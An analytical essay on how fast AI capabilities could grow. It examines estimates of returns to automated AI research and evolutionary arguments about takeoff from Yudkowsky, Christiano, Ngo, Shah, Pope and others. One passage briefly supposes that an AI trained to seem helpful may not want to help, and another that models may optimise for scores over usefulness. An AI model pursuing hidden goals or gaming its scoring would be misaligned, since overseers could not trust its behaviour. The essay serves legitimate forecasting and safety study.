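The evidence so far suggests that returns from AI have been high where a computer can check the answer and one organisation controls the whole process, as in mathematics and programming, but low, or at least slow to appear, where many people have to change how they work. For example, an employee with an excellent AI system can write a report in minutes, but the firm may gain nothing if a manager still takes a week to read it.

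### AI that improves AI

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe matter least at companies that develop AI, because these companies can adopt their own systems immediately. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the technological return could compound.

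Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. It is proportional to *E*^*r*, where *E* is the total research effort so far. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used *r* to argue that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

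Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and researchers have so far done 100 person-years of work. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

If *r* is 1, the first doubling of efficiency takes another 100 years' worth of work and the second takes 200. But twice as many researchers do the second batch, so both take equally long. If *r* is 2, total effort has to grow by only 41% for each doubling, so the first takes 41 years' worth of work and the second takes 59. With twice as many researchers, the second takes about 71% as long as the first, and progress accelerates. If *r* is ½, the first takes 300 and the second 1,200, so the second takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

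2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is less than 1 whenever *r* is greater than 1. The formula assumes that additional researchers do not duplicate one another's work. While humans do the research, *r* above 1 does not have this effect, because more efficient software does not create more people.

The newest estimate of *r* is 1.07, from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. AI systems have been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, which is 1.33 doublings, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings:

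1.33 / 1.24 ≈ 1.07

Tadepalli compares this with results from *Estimating idea production* (Erdil and colleagues, 2024), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each estimate.

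| Estimate | *r* | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Tadepalli, AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

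If *r* is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates very gradually. At 1.89, progress would become ten times as fast after efficiency had doubled seven times, a gain of about 130-fold. At 1.2 it would take 20 doublings, or a millionfold gain, and at 1.07 it would take 51. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion before it reached its limits. If *r* is 1.07, software might reach those limits before progress became ten times as fast.

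The time required also depends on the starting speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. From that pace, a tenfold acceleration would take a little over a year if *r* is 1.89, about three years if it is 1.2, and more than seven if it is 1.07. But Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to jump to about eight times its recent speed when AI takes over the research, which would cut each of these times to an eighth. Even if *r* is below 1, a large initial jump could therefore bring several years of progress in a few months before progress slows.

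All these estimates rest on weak data. The speed of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's calculation, which combines four estimates of it. One alone would give an *r* of about 1.4, and another about 0.1. The low estimate counts only improvements that help at any scale, which excludes most past gains because they came from methods that work best in very large training runs. If those methods help little without more chips, fixing the number of chips would remove much of the progress that *r* is meant to predict.

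The estimate of *r* also depends on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli counts staff, but researchers also use far more computing power for experiments than they once did. Cunningham and colleagues include this computing power and estimate that research effort grows about threefold a year. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, that gives an *r* of 0.84, which would mean progress slows down.

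Experiments could also become the bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well researchers can replace computing power. In their baseline estimate, the two substitute well for each other, but under other assumptions research needs both in nearly fixed proportions. In that case, millions of AI researchers would add little without more chips.

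Tadepalli adds the condition that, for acceleration to sustain itself, AI must keep taking over tasks that still require humans. Otherwise those tasks delay everything else. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain figures at random from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the model leaves out experimental computing and the data are too poor.

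Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through the effect of better models on research. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, made research 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that AI makes them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points in just over a year. This is probably too high, but even if it is correct, each point added only about 9%:

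4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The figure has probably been rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, two of the paper's economists write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their 9% measures how much more work AI does, but not whether it chooses better experiments, a benefit that Jaffe and Sherburn include. On their problems, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point makes experimental computing about 16% more productive. If the same were true of research at the leading companies, and AI did all of it, acceleration would sustain itself over most of the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues consider. If human researchers still accounted for a third of research spending, acceleration would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30%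 of spending. Experiments may already take more than that, since about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models.

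## How arguments about AI takeoff use human evolution

Estimates of *r* come from records of AI research, so they don't depend on claims about human evolution. Many people formed their expectations about takeoff before such records existed, when the rise of humans was the only known case of minds becoming far more capable than their predecessors. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of blog readers followed a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention making others possible, as gears led to steam engines and then railways. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to quickly pull far ahead of everyone else, and he based his argument partly on human evolution.

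### The leap from chimpanzees to humans

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the leap argument as the usual evidence for discontinuous progress in AI. It runs as follows:

1. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same overall anatomy.
2. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, which left natural selection little time for complicated changes.
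3. Yet humans build nuclear reactors, and chimpanzees do not come close.
4. Therefore a small improvement in a mind can bring vast power, and AI may make a similar leap.

The facts about brains and dates are not in much doubt, but it is less clear that the change was small. Yudkowsky thinks it was, because natural selection builds complicated machinery slowly. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection cannot favour B until A is common, and a mutation that depends on both has to wait for B as well. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, each mutation takes about 875 generations to spread. Six million years at 20 years per generation is 300,000 generations, enough for about 340 such steps in a row:

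300,000 / 875 ≈ 343

Many unrelated mutations could spread at the same time. Although 340 steps is not many for natural selection, an engineer would not consider 340 successive improvements to a machine a small change.

A nuclear reactor is also a poor measure of individual minds. People with brains the size of ours lived for about 300,000 years before anyone built one, in 1942. There are more than 20,000 times as many people as wild chimpanzees, and people can draw on a huge stock of knowledge. Individual ability therefore explains only part of the difference in achievement, which the leap argument attributes to it. Better brains were necessary, since chimpanzees could not have used a physics library. But knowledge and population changed too, so we cannot use the comparison to measure how much ability alone adds to technology.

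AI Impacts discusses a version of the argument that relies on brain size alone. If a brain four times as large makes the difference between an ape and an engineer, AI systems should improve enormously with more hardware. Yudkowsky himself doubts that size explains most of the difference, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. If enlarging an early hominin's brain had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. AI Impacts adds that if more hardware brought such gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time AI approached human ability. A jump in ability would then require some other sudden change, such as a new algorithm that made better use of the same hardware.

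Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, with each improvement in intelligence much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with us. He compares this to poison, which many species have without any of them taking over with far better poison than the rest. But until about 40,000 years ago humans did have close competitors, including the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours. They disappeared as our ancestors spread. Even when returns are diminishing, a species with a slight lead can end up alone if it displaces its nearest rivals.

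### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts that humans made a leap but denies that AI has to repeat it. In a 2018 passage quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he points out that a chimpanzee's life hardly depends on designing technology or accumulating culture. Selection therefore did not adjust chimpanzee brains for these tasks, and simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both. Selection also could not favour a skill because it would help distant descendants, and individuals gained little from knowledge that benefited the whole group. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so Christiano concludes that the usefulness of AI will probably rise steadily.

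AI Impacts makes the same objection and infers that anyone selecting for human-like success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that resembled humans but were somewhat less capable. A weak AI system would likewise resemble a mediocre engineer more than a chimpanzee, and would be worth using long before a better one arrived.

Field studies support Christiano's claim that individuals gained little. A Hadza hunter's household eats little of the large game he kills, and an inventor may fall behind neighbours who copy the invention with little effort. But the conclusion about AI also depends on developers being able to recognise what makes a system useful and select for it from the beginning. They can do this for many tasks, such as writing code that passes tests, but much less well for tasks whose results take years to judge.

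Christiano also put a limit on how much the leap can teach us about intelligence. Suppose that before looking at the evidence we give a 30% chance to his account of evolution, on which a leap would occur even if intelligence is like any other technology. Then the leap had at least a 30% chance of occurring if intelligence is ordinary, and at most a 100% chance if intelligence naturally advances in leaps. Learning about it can multiply the odds on the second view by at most 1/0.3, or 3.3. Someone who started out 20% confident in that view should end up no more than about 45% confident:

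0.20 / 0.80 × 3.33 ≈ 0.83

0.83 / 1.83 ≈ 0.45

If Christiano's account deserved only a 5% chance, the same person could become as much as 83% confident. Yudkowsky thinks a theory often deserves a low probability if it explains away the few inconvenient facts we have, so he and Christiano disagree partly about how probable Christiano's account is, which neither can measure.

### Yudkowsky's answer

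The fullest answer is in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky agreed that natural selection had not aimed at technology in either chimpanzees or humans, and that progress might look somewhat different when developers do aim at it. But he argued that selection adds only a few genes at a time, and humans became able to learn physics, chemistry and metallurgy all at once. Brains adapted to chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also design a reactor. He concluded that a small change to a mind adapted to a chimpanzee's problems can let it solve a far wider range of problems, regardless of what selection favoured.

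This version avoids much of Christiano's objection because it is about how much better design improves cognitive ability, and fitness matters only because selection for it produced the design. The argument applies to AI only if developers come across a similarly powerful change before less general systems have transformed the economy. The existence of humans shows that such minds are possible, but not how close any AI design is to one or what useful systems developers might build on the way.

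Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI had already developed along a different path from animals. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting it slightly after each batch of examples, can learn shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees. In 2021 he considered GPT-3 more general than an animal at a similar stage of mental evolution, though less intelligent than a chimpanzee. If such systems can do a lot of valuable work, AI development need not pass through a chimpanzee-like stage.

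Yudkowsky also objected to the idea that almost the same technology has almost the same effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls our "brain tech" but much less than 10% of our impact. He knew of no cryptocurrency that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions, and the Wright brothers' early prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the successful one. These examples show that an invention can be useless until it is nearly complete, but Yudkowsky chose them because they were sudden. AI Impacts looked at technology more broadly and concluded that a single advance rarely brings more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. It had verified about five advances that did and knew of several other likely ones.

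Some evidence has come in since 2021. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would improve in small steps from a poor start, and that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% and then to 41.3% over 13 months. That is fast, but it is not an overnight change from useless to superhuman. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from having much effect on economic output, and the weak effect on productivity so far is consistent with that. Neither result tests what happens when AI does nearly all AI research, the stage they disagreed about most.

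### Size, speed and smoothness

People on both sides often confuse how much extra intelligence is worth with how soon the benefits arrive and whether they arrive gradually or suddenly. Electricity was enormously valuable, but its benefits took decades to spread. Thomas Larsen complains that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts, and that people add unstated assumptions to them, such as that a slow takeoff would give everyone time to recognize the danger.

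Christiano's own definition of a slow takeoff illustrates the problem. It requires world output to double over a period of four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano also imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If every interval were half as long as the one before, the whole series would be over in a year:

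6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Ngo remarks that Christiano's takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view, and suggests classifying both men's positions as fast. Even a smooth takeoff can leave governments very little time to respond.

Gradual causes can also have abrupt effects. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI with a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. If every neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. At 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion, even though the two piles could be almost identical. How sudden the change is depends on the length of a generation, which is a fraction of a second for neutrons. If each generation took a month, as a round of AI research might, 10,000 of them would take more than 800 years. So crossing the threshold, which is one new neutron per neutron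 in the pile, does not by itself imply a fast takeoff. The speed also depends on how far above the threshold the process gets and how long each round of improvement takes.

Human evolution is little help in predicting how long AI development will take, although Yudkowsky proposed a way to use it. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus*, and then less than two million to produce us. If engineers needed 80 years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they took another 90 to reach human level. He argues that engineers can reach any design that evolution reached, and often others, because they can plan ahead. For example, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-finished wheel is of no use to an animal.

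The inference from human evolution to AI depends on the premise that the same steps are relatively hard for engineers and for natural selection. Yudkowsky himself raises the main difficulty, that the steps up to *Homo erectus* might be much easier for engineers than they were for evolution, and the last step only slightly easier. The history of AI gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could cross rough ground as well as a goat, even though animals were walking hundreds of millions of years before anyone played chess.

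### Ngo's test and Shah's objections

Ngo tested Christiano's reply by giving rough probabilities for two claims. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

If Christiano's reply requires a yes to both and the answers are independent, it has a 15% chance of being right:

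0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

A commenter on the post made this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was several layers deep in arguments and rebuttals, and that at each layer he became less sure they were arguing about the right thing. The 15% is too fragile to use as a forecast, but it shows how much of Christiano's reply depends on developers' behaviour.

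Chimpanzees are already fairly good at remembering, abstracting and reading one another's emotions, in Ngo's view, but they lack language, teaching and accurate imitation. He considered three possible main reasons:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% |
| Cultural skills are not very useful until other abilities are nearly human | 40% |
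| Cultural skills are too complex to acquire without those other abilities | 15% |

Christiano's reply fits best with a failure of selection. Under the other explanations, which together get 55%, AI might improve suddenly once its other abilities were good enough. For example, small improvements in copying can make a technique last much longer, so culture might become valuable rather abruptly as a species gets cleverer.

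Ngo points out that experts, including AI developers, can overlook a good idea for years. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. AI developers have the advantage of knowing that humans exist, though nobody understands human intelligence well enough to copy it.

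An insight may have a larger effect if it arrives later, when there is more hardware for it to improve. If it doubles the useful work of every chip, it adds the equivalent of 1,000 chips to a company that owns 1,000 and a million to a company that owns a million. Ngo thinks AI research increasingly works this way, because researchers now look mainly for ways to exploit more computing power. When insight can instead replace computing power, steady growth in hardware helps keep progress smooth.

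Developers may also fail to get the abilities they want, which Ngo calls "capabilities misspecification". They can train a system only on what they can measure and hope the skills carry over. GPT-3 learned to predict text, and its other abilities came as a by-product. Later systems show signs of this too. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, Claude Opus 5.0 was about half as efficient when the researchers hid the scoring method. If usefulness often comes as a by-product, AI's usefulness could jump, as that of human abilities did during evolution.

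In a comment on the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Ngo had misread the comparison. Ngo had asked whether evolution overlooked something. Shah answered that it had not, because culture did little to increase an individual's number of children, so selection never favoured it. Shah gave the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity better. Years of practice with mathematics let her learn algebra quickly, so a graph of her skill in algebra would show a sudden jump while a graph of her skill in physics rose steadily. It would be odd to conclude that she had been bad at learning algebra, since until then she had been learning physics.

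Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected this to produce steadier progress than human evolution did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Shah also found it strange to expect bigger jumps from less competent developers, because breakthroughs such as nuclear weapons come from deep understanding. Ngo replied that when people are slow to notice a powerful idea, they build up resources in the meantime, which the idea then lets them exploit at once.

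Shah's point about what selection favours seems right, and it removes much of the reason to expect AI to make a leap like the human one. But it does not address the worry about by-products. Developers want useful AI, but training selects for high scores, and usefulness can differ from scores just as technology differed from fitness in our ancestors.

### Gains that happen only once

Another objection to the leap argument accepts that humans gained enormously and denies that anyone can do it again. Yudkowsky sets it out against his own position:

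1. Humans achieve more than chimpanzees mainly because there are more of us, we share knowledge through language, and we can grasp abstractions such as algebra.
2. Becoming able to share knowledge or grasp abstractions is a threshold, and a species can cross it only once.
3. Humans have already crossed both thresholds.
4. Therefore AI will not gain as much over humans as humans gained over chimpanzees.

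Yudkowsky first responds that communication and individual intelligence depend on each other. Even if a device transferred skills directly between chimpanzees' brains, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that we are far past the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on ideas slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills, and a company could run thousands of copies of its best researcher.

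Crossing a threshold may still matter more than anything that follows. Yudkowsky compares populations that pool different shares of their thinking. The effect appears in a simple model where a group's output is the total work it pools, or one person's work if it pools nothing.

| Population | Share of work pooled | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
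| 100 million | 1% | 1,000,000 |

In the model, a thousand individuals who pool 1% of their work achieve more than 100 million who pool nothing. But a thousand who pool everything achieve less than 100 million who pool 1%, so perfect communication alone would not let a small number of AI systems overtake humanity. The model does not rule out a large number of them doing so, and it leaves out differences in ability.

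Yudkowsky asks in reply why the printing press and the Industrial Revolution seem to have brought larger gains than writing did, if humans had already crossed the main threshold. Printing made knowledge much easier to share, but the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries later and had other causes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The claim about abstraction has a parallel in computer science, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a similar theorem implies that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky answers that a person with endless paper and patience could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be in the simulation on paper. How quickly and naturally a mind handles an idea matters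 in practice, and people clearly differ in this.

The objection depends on the premise that no comparable threshold remains, and there is little evidence for it. Yudkowsky notes that every gain is a one-time gain in some sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new inventions keep coming. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, add hardware to them or carry out billions of steps without error, and any of these abilities could turn out to be another threshold. Still, the objection weakens the leap argument considerably. If sharing knowledge accounts for most of what separates us from chimpanzees, the leap is poor evidence of what a cleverer individual could do. AI Impacts says it would find the argument more convincing if individual humans proved radically better than apes on particular mental tests and this explained more of our success than sharing ideas does.

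Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) explains how a one-time gain could have been so abrupt. It contrasts natural selection, which changes genes slowly, with the brain's much faster learning. Before culture, most of what people learned died with them. Once they could pass it on, improvement across generations came mainly from learning. If people had been passing on 1% of what they learned and began to pass on half, the flow of knowledge between generations would have grown fiftyfold. An AI company already keeps its trained models, data and code, so it can't make a comparable gain by starting to preserve what was learned before.

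Pope expects AI systems to contribute to later ones in ways he calls "vaguely similar" to human culture. But he expects a smaller jump than humans made, because no new process would suddenly be many times faster than the one before it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that, on Pope's own account, humans pulled ahead through these same mechanisms. Both points can be true. AI systems that train their successors could improve very quickly, but how quickly depends on facts about AI research that the human case does not supply.

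### From stalled brains to stalled machines

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from human evolution:

1. If more intelligence were very valuable, natural selection would have kept increasing it.
2. Human brains stopped growing long ago, and ability seems to make only a modest difference to how many children people have.
3. Therefore more intelligence is not very valuable, and a machine would gain little by surpassing us.

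Hardly anyone defends this reverse argument at length. People mostly imply it, for example by asking why evolution has not already made us cleverer if cleverness is so useful. Miles comes closest to defending it, but he does not apply his limit on evolved minds to AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had seriously defended a "fizzle", in which better AI brings ever smaller gains. He suggested that people who expect nothing interesting to happen see no reason to write a paper about it.

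Yudkowsky sketches a case that AI self-improvement would fizzle, using computer science rather than evolution. On many problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. Suppose that a machine's ability equals the natural logarithm of the work done on it. A million units of work give an ability of 13.8. If the machine then contributes 13.8 units of work, its ability rises by only 0.000014, so self-improvement stalls almost immediately. We would need measurements of AI to tell whether AI research follows this pattern.

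Some evolutionary arguments are milder. AI Impacts observes that humans did not quickly go from human-level intelligence to anything far superior, although people usually attribute this to the limits of biological hardware. Yudkowsky himself finds it plausible that either the fitness return to thinking or the cognitive return to larger brains has levelled off in recent evolutionary history. He adds that this would not mean people had stopped becoming more intelligent, since a brain can improve without growing.

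The reverse argument depends on the premise that whatever limits the number of children a cleverer person has would also limit what a cleverer machine could discover. This is false for most of the known limits. A machine's size is not limited by a birth canal, it does not have to share food with a group, and its discoveries keep their value when everyone else improves. The premise would be more plausible if brains had stopped growing because extra tissue no longer made anyone cleverer. Even then, researchers can measure how much artificial networks gain from greater size, so they don't need to infer it from the evolution of human brains.

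Differences among living people are also evidence against a ceiling just above us. In an exchange on Econlib (2013), one participant told a sceptic that no one has all the gene variants that raise intelligence, and that a person who did would be far beyond the cleverest human so far. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that 1,000 places in the genome each have two equally common versions, one of which raises intelligence slightly. Everyone has two copies of each, so the average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of a possible 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22:

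√(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22.4

Someone with all 2,000 variants would have a genetic score about 45 standard deviations above average. The effects would surely not keep adding up that far, and some of the variants may be harmful in other ways. But there is no reason for the limit to be the best combination that chance has produced.

### Restatements since 2025

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, revived the case for a sudden takeoff. In the older scenario, a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes expects this from a future kind of AI, not from today's language models. His evidence is the human brain, which he thinks learns in a fairly simple way that was still enough for everything from stone tools to spaceflight.

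This argument is based on what brains can learn, not on how many children clever people had, so the main objection to the leap argument doesn't apply to it. Its bridging premise is that researchers will discover the brain's method more or less all at once, without first building partial versions that are already very valuable. An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a profitable method by now. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind rarely come many years late, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases, which show that people can miss a simple idea for a long time. However, suitcase design never attracted the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on AI, and the more researchers explore different approaches to AI, the less likely one small team is to find the method alone.

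Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but to argue about what an AI system would want. Soares brought up the analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked why the helpfulness of current chatbots should not give us hope. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. In the same way, training a system to behave helpfully may not make it want to help. Like Christiano's reply, the analogy relies on a gap between what selection favoured and what resulted, but it does not settle how much a system would gain from being cleverer.

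In 2026 Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues studied takeoff using data on AI research, without drawing on human evolution. The table lists the arguments that depend on evolution or on the brain it produced, except the one about goals.

| Argument | Observation | Payoff it measures | Conclusion about AI | Bridging premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | Humans build reactors with brains three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's | Technology, including the effects of population and shared knowledge | Size: small gains in intelligence can bring vast power | The difference in achievement comes from individual ability |
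| Evolutionary timing | *Homo erectus* took far longer to evolve than the step from there to us | None; it measures how long selection took to raise ability | Speed: the last step to human-level AI will be short | Engineers and natural selection find the same steps hard |
| Changed selection | Evolution did not select chimpanzees for technology | Fitness, in contrast to technology | Smoothness: usefulness will rise steadily | Developers can recognise and select for usefulness at every stage |
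| Wide generalisation | Brains adapted to making handaxes can also design reactors | Problem-solving ability | Smoothness: AI may improve in a jump | Developers will find a similar change before less general AI transforms the economy |
| One-time gains | Language and shared knowledge explain much of the human lead | Technology of whole populations | Size: AI will gain less over us than we gained over chimpanzees | No comparable threshold remains |
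| Wasted learning | Before culture, most of what people learned died with them | Accumulated knowledge | Smoothness: AI will improve less abruptly than humans did | AI has no comparable store of learning to release |
| Reverse | Brains stopped growing, and ability has a modest effect on family size | Fitness | Size: AI will gain little by surpassing us | Whatever limits children also limits discoveries |
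| Simple method | The same kind of brain learned both toolmaking and spaceflight | Problem-solving ability | Speed and smoothness: a small team could reach superintelligence suddenly | Researchers will find the method without building valuable partial versions first |
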